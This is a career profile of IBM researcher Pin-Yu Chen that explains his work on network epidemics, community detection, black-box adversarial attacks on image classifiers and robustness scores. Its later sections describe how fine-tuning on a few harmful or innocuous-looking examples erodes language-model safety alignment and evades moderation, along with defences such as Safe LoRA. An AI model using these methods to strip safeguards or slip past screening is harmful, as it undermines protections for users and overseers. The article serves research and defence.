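# Pin-Yu Chen: his career from network science to AI safety research at IBM

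## Training in Taiwan and Michigan, to 2016

Pin-Yu Chen is a principal research scientist at IBM's Thomas J. Watson Research Center in Yorktown Heights, New York. He works on how AI models go wrong, above all when someone is trying to make them go wrong. His best-known early work concerns adversarial examples: inputs, such as photographs, that someone has changed slightly and on purpose so that a model gets them wrong. A model's adversarial robustness is how well it keeps giving right answers under the worst small changes to its input. Chen co-wrote ZOO (2017), a method for finding adversarial examples, and CLEVER (2018), a way of scoring robustness. Since 2023 he has also worked on large language models, neural networks that learn from large amounts of text to produce text. Developers put these models through safety alignment, the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Customers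 then often fine-tune them, which means training the finished model further on a smaller dataset for a particular use. The computer science bibliography dblp, under *Pin-Yu Chen*, lists him as the fourth of seven authors of a 2024 conference paper whose title more or less gives away the result: *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*

Chen studied in the electrical engineering and computer science honours programme at National Chiao Tung University in Taiwan from 2005 to 2009, earning a bachelor's degree and spending autumn 2007 on exchange at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. He then completed a master's degree in communication engineering at National Taiwan University from 2009 to 2011. After a year of compulsory military service, he moved to the University of Michigan in 2012, and left in 2016 with a master's in statistics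 and a doctorate in electrical engineering and computer science. His doctoral adviser was Alfred Hero, according to the University of Michigan's *Alum Pin-Yu Chen receives 2024 Young Professional Industry Leadership Award*. O'Reilly's *Pin-Yu Chen*, a speaker biography for a 2018 conference, also lists a Chia-Lun Lo Fellowship from Michigan.

### Malware and messages as epidemics

In his early papers, most of them written with Kwang-Cheng Chen and Shin-Ming Cheng, Chen studied how viruses spread through phone networks and how messages pass from device to device, much as an epidemiologist studies the spread of a disease.

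In the textbook version of such a model, every device is either infected or not. An infected device contacts k others per unit of time, infects each healthy one with probability β, and recovers at a rate δ. The infected share of all devices, i, changes at the rate βk·i(1 − i) − δi. The outbreak dies out if βk is smaller than δ, and if βk is larger, the infected share settles at 1 − δ/(βk). With k = 4, β = 0.1 and δ = 0.2, half the devices end up infected.

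An engineer fighting malware wants to keep the infected share in this equation low, as in *On Modeling Malware Propagation in Generalized Social Networks* (2011), which Cheng led. The equation also applies to sending out a warning, but then the engineer wants a high share without exhausting the network, which is roughly the problem in *Optimal Control of Epidemic Information Dissemination over Networks* (2014).

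While Chen was a master's student, one of these papers won him his first prize, the GOLD Best Paper Award at the 2010 IEEE Global Communications Conference (GLOBECOM). According to *Pin-Yu Chen's Webpage*, the award was for *Information Epidemics in Complex Networks with Opportunistic Links and Dynamic Topology*, which he wrote with Kwang-Cheng Chen. Opportunistic links exist only while two devices happen to be within reach of each other, so the network changes shape as a message travels through it.

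### The point at which communities disappear

The main result of Chen's Michigan years concerns communities in graphs and, like epidemic models, has a tipping point. A graph is a set of nodes joined by links, and a community is a group of nodes with many links among themselves and few to other nodes, such as a circle of friends or a set of books that the same people buy. The question is whether a computer can recover the groups from the list of links alone.

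A standard way to try is spectral clustering. Chen and Hero (2014), in *Phase Transitions in Spectral Community Detection*, which appeared in a journal the following year, describe it in three steps:

1. Build the graph's Laplacian matrix L. Its diagonal holds each node's number of links, and it has −1 wherever two nodes share a link and 0 elsewhere.
2. Compute the Fiedler vector, which gives every node a number. The numbers must sum to zero and their squares to one. Among all such assignments, the Fiedler vector is the one that makes linked nodes differ as little as possible: it minimises the sum, over all links, of the squared difference between the two ends.
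3. Sort the nodes into two clusters according to their numbers, using a standard procedure called K-means.

The minimum in step 2 is the algebraic connectivity, λ₂. It measures how hard the graph is to split, and it is zero when the graph is already in separate pieces.

Chen and Hero asked when this procedure stops working. They took two groups of nodes and let each have any internal structure, as long as it was connected. Then they added links between the groups at random, with each possible link appearing with the same probability p. In large networks, the clustering stays almost perfect until p reaches a critical value, then collapses rather than worsening gradually.

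The reason is that either of two ways of assigning the numbers can give the smaller total, as a short calculation for two groups of equal size shows. Let n be the total number of nodes. The correct split gives every node in one group the value 1/√n and every node in the other −1/√n. Links inside a group then add nothing to the sum. Each link between the groups adds 4/n, and there are about pn²/4 of them, so the total is pn. The wrong split gives every node in one group the value zero and divides the other group where it is most weakly connected. Its total is the algebraic connectivity of the divided group, λ₂(L₁), plus about pn/2 for the links between groups. As p rises, the total for the correct split grows twice as fast as the total for the wrong one. Eventually the wrong split has the smaller total, and the Fiedler vector no longer carries any information about the real boundary.

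Chen and Hero prove, with results from random matrix theory, that the Fiedler vector of a large network must take one of these two forms. For equal groups they state the critical value as

p* = [λ₂(L₁) + λ₂(L₂) − |λ₂(L₁) − λ₂(L₂)|] / n

where L₁ and L₂ are the Laplacians of the two groups taken alone. The expression looks worse than it is. The top line is just twice the smaller of the two connectivities, so the group that is easier to pull apart sets the limit for both.

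Suppose there are two groups of 2,000 people, and any two members are linked with probability 0.3 in one group and 0.2 in the other. The algebraic connectivity of a large random group is close to its size times its link probability, which gives 600 and 400. The threshold for p, the probability of a link between the groups, is then (600 + 400 − 200)/4,000, or 0.2. At p = 0.1, the correct split has a total of 400 and the competing split has 600, and spectral clustering finds the groups. At p = 0.3, the totals are 1,200 and 1,000, and spectral clustering fails to find them. At the threshold, a member of the sparser group has about 400 links inside the group and about 400 outside it.

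The simulations roughly agree with the limit formula. For two groups of 2,000 nodes, both with an internal link probability of 0.25, the formula predicts a collapse at 0.25, while Chen and Hero found it at 0.2142 on average over 500 runs. They expect the difference to shrink to nothing as the network grows. The gap arises because the algebraic connectivity can hardly exceed the number of links of the most poorly connected node, and in a random group of 2,000 some node always has far fewer links than average.

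A second simulation shows why they allowed for any internal structure. Each group had 500 nodes with an average of 100 links each, arranged in a "small-world" pattern, in which most links within a group join near neighbours. Purely random groups of that density would stay detectable, in the large-network limit, until p reached about 0.2, but these became undetectable at 0.0566. Detectability depends on whether a group can be split by cutting relatively few links, not just on how many links it has. At the extremes, two groups in which every node is linked to every other stay detectable up to p = 1, while for two large star-shaped groups, in which every link runs through one central node, the threshold shrinks to zero.

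The companion paper, *Universal Phase Transition in Community Detectability under a Stochastic Block Model* (2014), suggests that much of this limit comes from the method rather than the problem. In it, Chen and Hero analysed a different technique, spectral modularity, which looks for groups with more internal links than chance would produce. They assumed that links inside each group are also random, with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and found a threshold of √(p₁p₂). For the two groups of 2,000 above, that is about 0.245, so modularity should find communities that spectral clustering misses when p lies between 0.2 and 0.245.

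The modularity threshold also doesn't depend on the relative sizes of the groups, which is what "universal" means in the title. For spectral clustering with groups of unequal size, Chen and Hero could only show that the threshold lies between two bounds. With groups of 3,000 and 1,000 and an internal link probability of 0.3 in both, those bounds are 0.1 and 0.3, while the modularity threshold is 0.3.

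On real networks, nobody knows p or the true groups in advance, so Chen and Hero proposed running the clustering, estimating p and the two bounds from the groups it returns, and trusting the result only if the estimated p is below the lower bound. They tried this on a network of 105 American political books, in which two books were linked if the same customers often bought both on Amazon. The estimated p was 0.0073, well below the lower bound of 0.0127. Leaving aside 13 books labelled neutral, spectral clustering put two books on the wrong political side, and the modularity method misplaced three.

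Their other test used a model power grid of 73 stations in three parts. The first cut separated one part perfectly, although the estimate (0.0017) was slightly above the lower bound (0.0016). The second cut, between the two remaining parts, gave an estimate of 0.0078, above the upper bound of 0.0047. This was a clear warning of errors, and spectral clustering misplaced eight stations. Modularity misplaced 14, so its theoretical advantage did not appear on either network.

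That is encouraging but limited evidence, because it covers only three cuts on two small networks and the theory is about very large ones. The check is also a little circular, since the numbers used to detect a bad clustering come from that clustering. And the theory assumes that links between communities are spread evenly at random, which is rarely true in real networks. Still, a method that gives some warning when it fails is more useful than one that returns two groups whatever the data look like.

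Chen and Hero then applied the theory to a practical problem: anyone who clusters a graph must first decide how many clusters to look for, and there was no settled way to do it. In *Phase Transitions and a Model Order Selection Criterion for Spectral Graph Clustering*, Chen and Hero (2016) presented AMOS, a procedure that uses this kind of phase-transition analysis to choose the number automatically. They checked the theory on simulated graphs and the procedure on real network data.

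### Attacks on networks

Chen also kept writing about attacks on networks. In this literature, a random attack disables nodes by chance, as equipment failures do, while an intentional attack targets the most important nodes, often the best-connected ones. Many networks that survive a good deal of random damage break apart quickly under intentional attack.

He presented *Intentional Attack and Fusion-based Defense Strategy in Complex Networks* with Kwang-Cheng Chen in 2011. "Fusion" means pooling reports from many nodes to decide whether an attack is under way. Papers on the smart grid (the electricity network with communications built in) and the Internet of Things followed in 2012 and 2014. He and Hero wrote *Assessing and Safeguarding Network Resilience to Centrality Attacks* (2014), where centrality is a score of how important a node is to the network. He and Cheng wrote *Sequential Defense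 against Random and Intentional Attacks in Complex Networks* (2015). By 2016 he was also using graph methods to detect intruders in computer systems, in a conference paper with Sutanay Choudhury and Hero.

These titles bear a real but fairly loose resemblance to his later work, with an attacker, a defender and a measure of how much damage a system can take. The attacker in these papers removes nodes or spreads malware rather than altering an image to fool a classifier. The community-detection theorem has no attacker, since its troublesome links arrive at random, whereas adversarial robustness is about the worst change an opponent could choose. Chen's 2018 biography, as O'Reilly printed it, gives adversarial machine learning as his recent focus and network analysis as something he is "also interested in", without claiming that one led to the other.

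Chen's early collaborators are easier to trace into his later work than his early ideas are. He lists Shin-Ming Cheng, his co-author on malware research in 2011, as a co-author of a 2019 paper on AutoZOOM, a method for attacking neural networks. He also lists Hero as a co-author of a 2020 primer on zeroth-order optimization, the technique of estimating slopes from function values alone, which gave ZOO its name.

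## Measuring how easily neural networks are fooled, 2017 to 2022

By 2017 Chen was at IBM, working on neural networks that classify images. Over the next few years he and his co-authors developed attacks on these networks, a score for their robustness and a method for proving that they are robust. The field has since moved on, and evaluators now mostly run several strong attacks, adapted to any defence the model has, and use verification software when the model is small enough for a proof.

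In a 2019 TechTalks interview, *Robust AI*, Chen explained why he cared about worst cases. Some classifiers already beat people on standard test images, and he worried that this made them look ready for use. Accuracy is an average over ordinary pictures, whereas robustness, he said, "is about worst-case scenario performance", such as how easily someone could make a self-driving car misread a stop sign. He added that even without an attacker, models in use encounter conditions that were missing from their training data. This supports his research less directly, because fog and dirt don't specifically alter the pixels that would do the most damage.

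### Attacks that use only a model's answers

The usual way to find an adversarial example is to follow the gradient, which shows how a model's scores would change if each pixel value rose slightly. Anyone with the model's internal weights can compute the gradient quickly, but a commercial service normally keeps the weights secret and returns only scores, such as 99 percent for "cat". A black-box attack searches for adversarial examples using only those scores.

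Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, estimated the slopes instead. They defined a quantity f that measures how far the attacker is from success. For an attacker who wants a particular wrong answer, f is the logarithm of the highest competing score minus the logarithm of the wanted one, and it stops at zero once the wanted answer leads. The attack tries to make f small while keeping the image close to the original. To find the slope for one pixel value x, it raises that value by a tiny amount h, lowers it by the same amount, and compares the results:

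[f(x + h) − f(x − h)] / 2h

If h is 0.0001 and f is 3.0002 after the rise and 3.0006 after the fall, the slope is −2, so raising this value helps the attacker.

Inception-v3, a large classifier that ZOO attacked, has 268,203 input values, so estimating one full set of slopes requires 536,406 queries, and an attack may need hundreds of sets. ZOO therefore estimates only 128 slopes before each update to the image. It can also search over a coarse pattern of 32 by 32 pixels, enlarged to cover the whole image, and refine the pattern if the coarse one fails.

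On small images of handwritten digits and everyday objects, ZOO always succeeded when the goal was to cause any wrong answer. When the goal was a specific wrong answer, it succeeded in 98.9 percent of attempts on the digits and 96.8 percent on the objects. It caused Inception-v3 to misclassify 88.9 percent of 150 images, within about 20 minutes each, but the changes to the images were about three times as large as those made by an attack with full access to the weights.

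TechTalks somewhat overstates this work's novelty by crediting it with first showing that hidden models are vulnerable. Earlier attackers had trained a substitute model on the target's answers, then tried images that fooled the substitute on the target. In Chen and colleagues' tests on the digits, that method produced a chosen wrong answer at most 26.7 percent of the time. ZOO added evidence that an attacker who sees only the model's scores can succeed nearly as reliably as one with full access, at least on small images. Hiding the weights makes an attack slower and means it needs more resources, but it doesn't protect the model.

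Huan Zhang, an equal first author, was an IBM intern from the University of California, Davis, where Cho-Jui Hsieh worked. The two had experience with zeroth-order optimization, having published on it in 2016. Hsieh remained a regular co-author, including on Sign-OPT, a 2020 attack on models that return a label without any scores.

*AutoZOOM* (Tu, Ting and colleagues, 2018) aimed to reduce the number of queries needed to attack a model. Chun-Chen Tu and Paishun Ting, both at Michigan, were equal first authors with Chen.

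The first change was to nudge all the pixel values at once in a random direction, instead of testing them separately, and measure the slope along that direction. This takes two queries however large the image is. The estimate is crude, but good enough to make progress. Once the attack succeeds, AutoZOOM can average over several directions to make the alteration less visible. The second change was to start from a small pattern and enlarge it, either by ordinary image resizing or with an autoencoder, a network trained to rebuild images from compressed versions.

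In the best-known example, the attacker wanted Inception-v3 to classify a bagel as a "grand piano". AutoZOOM cut the number of queries needed from 1.16 million to about 200,000, according to TechTalks. The article gives a price of $1 per thousand queries for online services, which would reduce the cost of the attack from about $1,160 to about $200.

The bagel was a hard case that Chen's team had picked for ZOO because an easier attack on it had failed. Tu and colleagues report that across 50 images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the average number of queries before the first success fell from 2,226,405 with ZOO to 13,525 with AutoZOOM, or from about $2,200 to under $14. The success rate rose from 76 to 100 percent. Replacing the autoencoder with ordinary resizing raised the average only to 14,229 queries, so the autoencoder added little. The version of ZOO in this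 comparison already used a small pattern, so most of the reduction probably came from the random directions. But AutoZOOM still needed the small pattern, because without it the attack never succeeded on ImageNet within 200,000 queries.

Chen wanted developers to use such attacks to test their models before release. He acknowledged in the interview that people with worse intentions might find AutoZOOM useful too.

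### Sijia Liu and the cost of a query

Sijia Liu, a co-author of AutoZOOM, worked with Chen on the theory behind these attacks. According to his *Curriculum Vitae* (Liu, 2021), he finished a doctorate at Syracuse University in 2016 and that July became a postdoctoral researcher in Alfred Hero's group at Michigan, which Chen left the same year. Liu worked at IBM from January 2018 to December 2020, then became an assistant professor at Michigan State University.

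Their first joint papers, in 2017, were about graphs and networks, close to Chen's doctoral work. By 2018 they were writing about zeroth-order optimization, at first with Hero. Further papers covered reducing noise in slope estimates and using only the sign of each slope. The 2020 primer surveyed the field.

These attacks all have to balance accuracy against the number of queries. In AutoZOOM, averaging over q random directions makes the estimate less noisy but takes q + 1 queries. In a standard result that Tu and colleagues cite, the error after T steps shrinks in proportion to √(d/T), where d is the number of values being optimized, so an attacker optimizing twice as many values needs twice as many steps to reach the same error. Going from 268,203 values to the 3,072 in a 32-by-32 colour pattern would cut the steps by a factor of about 87. This is only a rough guide, because the small pattern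 may not contain a good attack, but it explains why a coarser search can take far fewer queries.

### CLEVER, and the objection to it

A successful attack proves that a change of a certain size can fool a model, but a failed attack proves very little because a better one might have worked. A cautious user wants to know the size below which no change can fool the model. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, proposed a way to estimate this size without running any attack, and called the result the CLEVER score.

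The calculation divides the top class's lead over another class by the fastest rate at which that lead can shrink. If a model's top class leads the runner-up by 2 points, and that lead can shrink by at most 4 points for each unit of change to the image, then no change smaller than 2/4, or 0.5, can close the gap. The full score repeats this for every competing class and takes the smallest result, because a class further behind may catch up faster. For example, a class that trails by 3 points but can gain up to 10 points per unit of change would lower the score to 0.3.

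Weng and colleagues proved that this reasoning is sound if the rate is the true maximum over all images near the original. Because checking every such image is impossible, they took 500 batches of 1,024 random points near the original for each image and competing class, and recorded the highest rate in each batch. They then estimated the true maximum from these values using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large or small values.

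The theorem uses the true rate, but the score uses an estimate. In the two-class example, if the true rate is 4 but the estimate from the samples is 2, the score is 1 instead of 0.5. A change of 0.6 might then fool a model that appeared safe up to 1.

In the original experiments, between 15 and 25 percent of the scores for Inception-v3 were larger than a change that had already fooled the model, with changes measured by Euclidean distance (the square root of the summed squares of the pixel changes). For two other ImageNet models, the figure was at most 4 percent. Weng and colleagues note that the excess on Inception-v3 was fairly small, but any excess means the score was not a true lower limit on the change needed to fool the model.

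Three months later, Ian Goodfellow, a Google researcher known for early work on adversarial examples, showed that the error could be arbitrarily large. His paper, *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018), gives a simple counterexample in which a vulnerable classifier gets an added first step that rounds each pixel value to one of 255 levels. The classifier works almost exactly as before and remains easy to fool, but its scores are now flat nearly everywhere, with sudden jumps between levels. Every sampled slope is zero, so the estimated rate is also zero, and the CLEVER score rises to the highest value the procedure allows.

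This is an extreme case of gradient masking, which makes a model's slopes useless to an attacker without removing its adversarial examples. CLEVER's theorem doesn't cover functions with jumps, but Goodfellow pointed out that each jump could be replaced with a very short, steep ramp. The theorem would then apply, yet random samples would still almost never land on a ramp. He added that rounding errors inside a computer can flatten slopes by accident, and that CLEVER doesn't detect this. He also noted that CLEVER only estimates a bound and doesn't establish one.

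Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, replied that the score is meant for designers who can see inside the model. A designer who knows about the rounding step can keep it when computing the model's outputs but ignore it when computing the slopes, since a rounded image is nearly the same as the original. They tested this on an ImageNet model with two masking steps, coarser colours and JPEG compression. The CLEVER scores were 19 to 28 percent lower than without the masks, so the masks no longer made the model look safer. They also pointed out that CLEVER is computed from the model's raw outputs, before they are converted to probabilities, which avoids one common source of flat slopes.

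The reply deals with Goodfellow's staircase, as he had half expected, since he had already said that a user who knew about the step could remove it. It doesn't deal with masking that nobody has noticed, or with flat slopes that arise deeper inside the network. Four years later, *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) still said that finding hidden masking meant designing a stronger attack for each suspect model, which was "often non-obvious and time consuming." Goodfellow's main point therefore stands. CLEVER can help compare models, but a high score doesn't guarantee that a model is safe.

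### CNN-Cert: a proof instead of an estimate

A robustness certificate is a proof that no change to a given input below a stated size can alter the model's answer. *CNN-Cert* (2018) produced certificates for convolutional networks, then the standard design for image recognition. Akhilan Boopathy, Tsui-Wei Weng and Luca Daniel of MIT wrote it with Chen and Liu of IBM. Weng and Daniel had already worked on certificates for simpler networks, and Daniel was the MIT lead on a joint grant with IBM for provably robust networks. Daniel and Chen later worked together on language models as well.

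The difficulty is that every layer of a network applies a function whose graph is not a straight line. A common one, ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone. CNN-Cert encloses each of these functions between two straight lines. If the input y to a ReLU lies between −1 and 3, for example, the output is at least y and at most 0.75(y + 1). Straight lines are easy to combine, so the method can carry these limits through the layers to get an upper and a lower limit on every final score, in terms of the original pixels.

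The method then tests a size of change. If the lowest possible score for the right class is still above the highest possible score for its competitor, that size is safe and the method tries a larger one. Otherwise, it tries a smaller one. The result holds against every attack, including those not yet invented, but only for one image at a time. Chen stressed in the interview that some images are easier to manipulate than others, so a plain yes or no for the whole model makes little sense.

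The price is caution. Each pair of lines leaves some slack, and the slack builds up from layer to layer. Boopathy and colleagues' own averages, mostly over ten test images, show how much this matters:

| Network and measure of change | Proved safe (CNN-Cert) | Estimated (CLEVER) | Exact limit | Found by attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers, digits; largest change to any pixel | 0.0371 | 0.0526 | 0.0830 | 0.0871 |
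| Small residual network, digits; Euclidean distance | 0.0739 | 0.7046 | unknown | 0.2892 |
| Seven layers, small ImageNet photographs; largest change to any pixel | 0.0003 | 0.0056 | unknown | 0.4773 |

The first network is small enough to calculate the safe range exactly. The certificate covers less than half of that range, CLEVER's estimate is closer, and the attack succeeds with a change just above the limit. In the second row, CLEVER's average is more than twice the size of a change that fooled the network, even without deliberate masking. This result, from a paper by CLEVER's creators, is the clearest evidence for Goodfellow's worry.

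The third row shows the weakness of proofs. The certificate took about an hour and a half to compute and is over a thousand times smaller than the change the attack needed. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an ordinary image file can't store a change as small as 0.0003. The method was quick on smaller networks, taking 2.33 seconds in one case where an older technique took 853. For large models in 2018, though, researchers had to choose between an estimate that might be wrong and a proof too weak to be useful.

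### Eighteen models compared

CLEVER was also one of several measures used in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018), by equal first authors Dong Su of IBM and Huan Zhang, with colleagues. The team compared 18 existing ImageNet classifiers from seven design families, ranging from AlexNet (2012), with 56.9 percent accuracy, to NASNet (2017), with 82.7 percent. They ran four kinds of attack on 1,000 images, leaving out those that a model already got wrong, and computed CLEVER scores for 100 of the images.

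The more accurate models were generally easier to fool. For the models with the best combinations of accuracy and robustness, the change needed to fool them fell in a straight line with the logarithm of their error rate:

largest pixel change = 0.029 × ln(error rate) + 0.062

This gives about 0.038 for AlexNet and about 0.011 for NASNet. Halving the error rate lowers robustness by 0.02, which is over half of AlexNet's robustness. The trend also held on the 327 images that all 18 models classified correctly, so it didn't come from testing different models on different images.

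Su and colleagues fitted the formula to just six models, chosen because no other model was both more accurate and harder to fool. Among the other models, low accuracy did not make a model harder to fool. One small model for mobile phones was right 59.1 percent of the time and was still among the easiest to fool. A model's design family mattered more than its size. The formula also can't be a general law, because its line reaches zero at about 88 percent accuracy, where any change at all would fool a model, and later classifiers have passed that level.

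The team also tested, for all 306 ordered pairs of models, whether an image made to fool the first would fool the second. This usually worked only when both models belonged to the same design family. The exception was VGG, an older and simpler design. Images made to fool VGG often fooled the other models too, which makes it a good starting point for an attacker who knows nothing about the target.

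*On the uncertainty principle of neural networks* (2022), by other researchers, cites the main result as support for a general trade-off between accuracy and robustness. But the 18 models also differ in age, design and size, so comparing finished models can't isolate the effect of accuracy. The result better supports a more modest conclusion, that accuracy is a poor guide to robustness and developers should measure both.

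Chen drew roughly that lesson in slides for a 2021 workshop at the US standards agency, NIST. Chen (2021), in *Holistic Adversarial Robustness of AI Models*, put the 18-model result under the heading "Accuracy ≠ Adversarial Robustness". He then proposed four levels of robustness:

1. Performance on fixed test sets with natural disturbances or random noise.
2. Performance against the worst change of a single type, such as small changes to pixel values.
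3. Performance against several types of attack.
4. Robustness that doesn't depend on the particular input.

CLEVER and CNN-Cert belong at the second level. They measure a network's robustness to small changes in the pixel values of one image, so they don't cover changes such as a sticker on a stop sign.

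## The move to language-model safety, from 2023

Chen's two textbooks reflect the change in his subject. He published *Adversarial Robustness for Machine Learning* with Cho-Jui Hsieh in 2022, and *Introduction to Foundation Models*, about the large general-purpose models that include LLMs, with Sijia Liu in 2025. Based on the publication list on his website, the change began in 2023, with conference papers that included one on detecting machine-written text and another on social bias in generated code. His 2024 papers include work on the risks of fine-tuning and on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a safety-aligned model answer a request it should refuse. He also continued to work on adversarial robustness, with a 2024 paper on a new score for it.

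### Safety checks as signal detection

Chen gave talks called "AI Model Inspector" in 2022, and the next year he and Payel Das, an IBM colleague, published "AI Maintenance: A Robustness Perspective". Both titles suggest that an AI model, like a machine, needs regular checks. Chen (2025) developed this idea further in *Computational Safety for Generative AI*, using hypothesis testing, which engineers also use to decide whether a radar blip is a plane or noise.

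A safety check in this scheme decides between two possibilities, such as whether a prompt is ordinary or a jailbreak. It computes a number from the prompt and raises an alarm if the number passes a threshold. A more sensitive threshold catches more jailbreaks but also blocks more ordinary prompts. Chen treats other problems the same way, including whether a fine-tuning update damages a model's safety and whether a machine wrote a text.

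He concludes that engineers can reuse much of what they already have: "We don't (and shouldn't) need to build safety guardrails from scratch for GenAI." He pairs jailbreaks with adversarial examples, malicious instructions with poisoned training data, and alignment with the handling of unfamiliar data. RADAR, a text detector from 2023, is an example of this reuse. It was trained against a second model that kept rewording text to fool it, much as engineers train image classifiers on adversarial examples. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, rewording lowered one rival detector's score from 0.904 to 0.426, while RADAR's stayed at about 0.86.

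The analogy is weakest on the limits of an attack and the definition of a right answer, which were both exact in the image work. An attacker on an image classifier may change the pixels only by a stated amount, and a slightly altered stop sign is still a stop sign. A jailbreaker can rewrite the whole prompt, so there is no obvious counterpart to the safe distance that CLEVER estimates, and whether an answer is harmful is a matter of judgement. The pairing of alignment with unfamiliar data is looser still, because people disagree about what a model should refuse.

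Chen concedes that someone has to supply a "judge function", either a list of refusal phrases or another AI model, to decide which answers were harmful. A phrase list can miss a harmful answer that opens with an apology, and an AI judge has its own biases. He calls better judges important but leaves them outside the paper, which is a large omission because every success rate in this field depends on a judge.

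The paper also contains his most general statements about AI safety. He wants a system that can "use AI to govern AI", finding and fixing risks by itself while people control how much oversight they keep. He thinks companies should treat safety as a public good and pursue it through open science, rather than compete over it.

### What fine-tuning does to a safe model

This line of work began with *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng et al., 2023), which Chen wrote with six others. Xiangyu Qi, Yi Zeng and Tinghao Xie led the project, Prateek Mittal and Peter Henderson supervised it, and Ruoxi Jia was the other co-author. The team investigated whether a model's safety training survives when a customer fine-tunes it.

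They tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat before and after fine-tuning, giving each model 330 harmful requests in 11 categories drawn from the two companies' lists of forbidden uses. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 (harmless) to 5. The table gives the share of answers that scored 5.

| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before and after |
|---|---|---|
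| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| Alpaca (ordinary instructions) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (ordinary instructions) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

The starting rates differ because the team gave the models different standing instructions for each dataset. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20.

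Screening the customer's data is only a partial defense. Qi and colleagues also wrote ten examples with no openly harmful content, and OpenAI's moderation tool flagged none of them. Fine-tuning on these examples raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 0 to 87.3 percent. Adding examples of refusals to the training data helped more. Mixing 100 of them with the 100 harmful examples lowered the rate from 91.8 to 23.0 percent. With the Alpaca dataset, 1,000 refusals lowered it only from 31.8 to 22.1 percent, still four times the rate before fine-tuning.

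The authors suggest two reasons why ordinary data makes a model less safe. The model may forget its safety training, or learning to be more helpful may conflict with learning to refuse. Their experiments don't show which explanation is right.

GPT-4 is a rough judge, but its errors can't explain a jump from 2 to 89 percent. Fine-tuning on ordinary data damages safety less, and less consistently. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four newer small models on harmless data in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, a study for the Canadian AI Safety Institute. Harmfulness generally rose during the first passes through the data and then fell. The two largest models finished about as safe as they had started, and one of the others became safer.

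### Safe LoRA

Many customers fine-tune a model with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. A layer with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has about 16.8 million weights. LoRA writes the change to that layer as the product of two thin matrices. If these are 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096, there are only 65,536 numbers to train.

Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, proposed a repair that needs no extra data or training. Five of the six authors were at National Yang Ming Chiao Tung University, the successor to the university where Chen took his first degree. The method works on each layer separately:

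1. Subtract the weights of an unaligned model from those of its aligned version. Meta publishes both for Llama. The difference, V, records what alignment changed.
2. Fine-tune the aligned model with LoRA as usual, which produces an update to the layer.
3. Project the update onto V, which means keeping the part that lies along V and discarding the rest.
4. Compare the update with its projection. The similarity is 1 if they lie in the same direction and 0 if the update is at right angles to V. If it falls below a chosen threshold, use the projection; otherwise, leave the update alone.

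Suppose a layer had two weights, alignment had changed them by (3, 4), and the threshold was 0.35. An update of (2, 1) has a similarity of 0.89, so Safe LoRA keeps it. An update of (2, −1) has a similarity of 0.18, so Safe LoRA replaces it with (0.24, 0.32), the part that lies along (3, 4).

The toy example also shows a gap in the method, which checks whether an update lies on the same line as V but not which way it points. An update of (−3, −4) would undo the alignment exactly, yet it passes with a similarity of 1 because it lies on that line. V also captures more than safety, because the same training teaches a model to follow instructions and hold a conversation.

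Hsu and colleagues' own results were good all the same. These are for Llama-2-7B-Chat, which started with a harmfulness score of 1.058 out of 5:

| Fine-tuning data | Harmfulness, LoRA → Safe LoRA | Usefulness, LoRA → Safe LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 4.66 → 1.055 | 4.54 → 6.34 out of 10 |
| 1,000 dialogue summaries and 100 harmful examples | 2.63 → 1.297 | 50.66% → 49.79% |
| Alpaca | 2.25 → 1.09 | 5.06 → 5.62 out of 10 |

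The top row is less impressive than it looks, because Safe LoRA more or less cancelled the fine-tuning. The team projected every layer, and the model ended up with almost exactly its original scores (its usefulness had been 6.31). That is the right outcome for harmful data, but a customer could get the same result by not fine-tuning the model.

The summaries are a better test because the model had something useful to learn from them. Before fine-tuning, its usefulness score, which measures overlap with reference summaries, was 34 percent. Ordinary LoRA added nearly 17 points, and Safe LoRA kept nearly 16 of them while changing only about 11 percent of the layers. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Safe LoRA had to change about 35 percent of the layers.

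Later tests were less favorable. On Llama models, Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that Safe LoRA usually made answers safer but lowered accuracy, by about eight or nine points for the smallest model on science questions. With one Qwen model it improved both safety and accuracy on school mathematics, and with another it made both worse on science. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) disputes the premise that safety has separate directions in a model.

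The Canadian team also encountered the judge problem that Chen had set aside. Models fine-tuned on multiple-choice questions began to answer harmful requests with a single letter. The AI judge marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe, so some of the apparent loss of safety came from incoherent answers rather than harmful ones.

### Defences during and before fine-tuning

Safe LoRA repairs a model after fine-tuning, while Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Shape it Up!*, tried to prevent the damage during fine-tuning. A provider can already use a guardrail model, which labels text as safe or unsafe, to filter out bad training examples. But the filter must keep or drop each answer as a whole, even if the answer begins with a refusal and goes on to give harmful advice.

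Peng and colleagues therefore ran the guardrail on partial answers, a piece at a time. Each piece gets a score s between 0 and 1 for how safe the answer looks so far, and training minimises

s × (error in imitating the text) + (1 − s) × λ × (distance from the original model)

where λ is a fixed weight and the distance measures how far the two models' predictions for the next word differ. At s = 0.95 the model mostly learns from the text. At s = 0.05 it mostly stays as it was.

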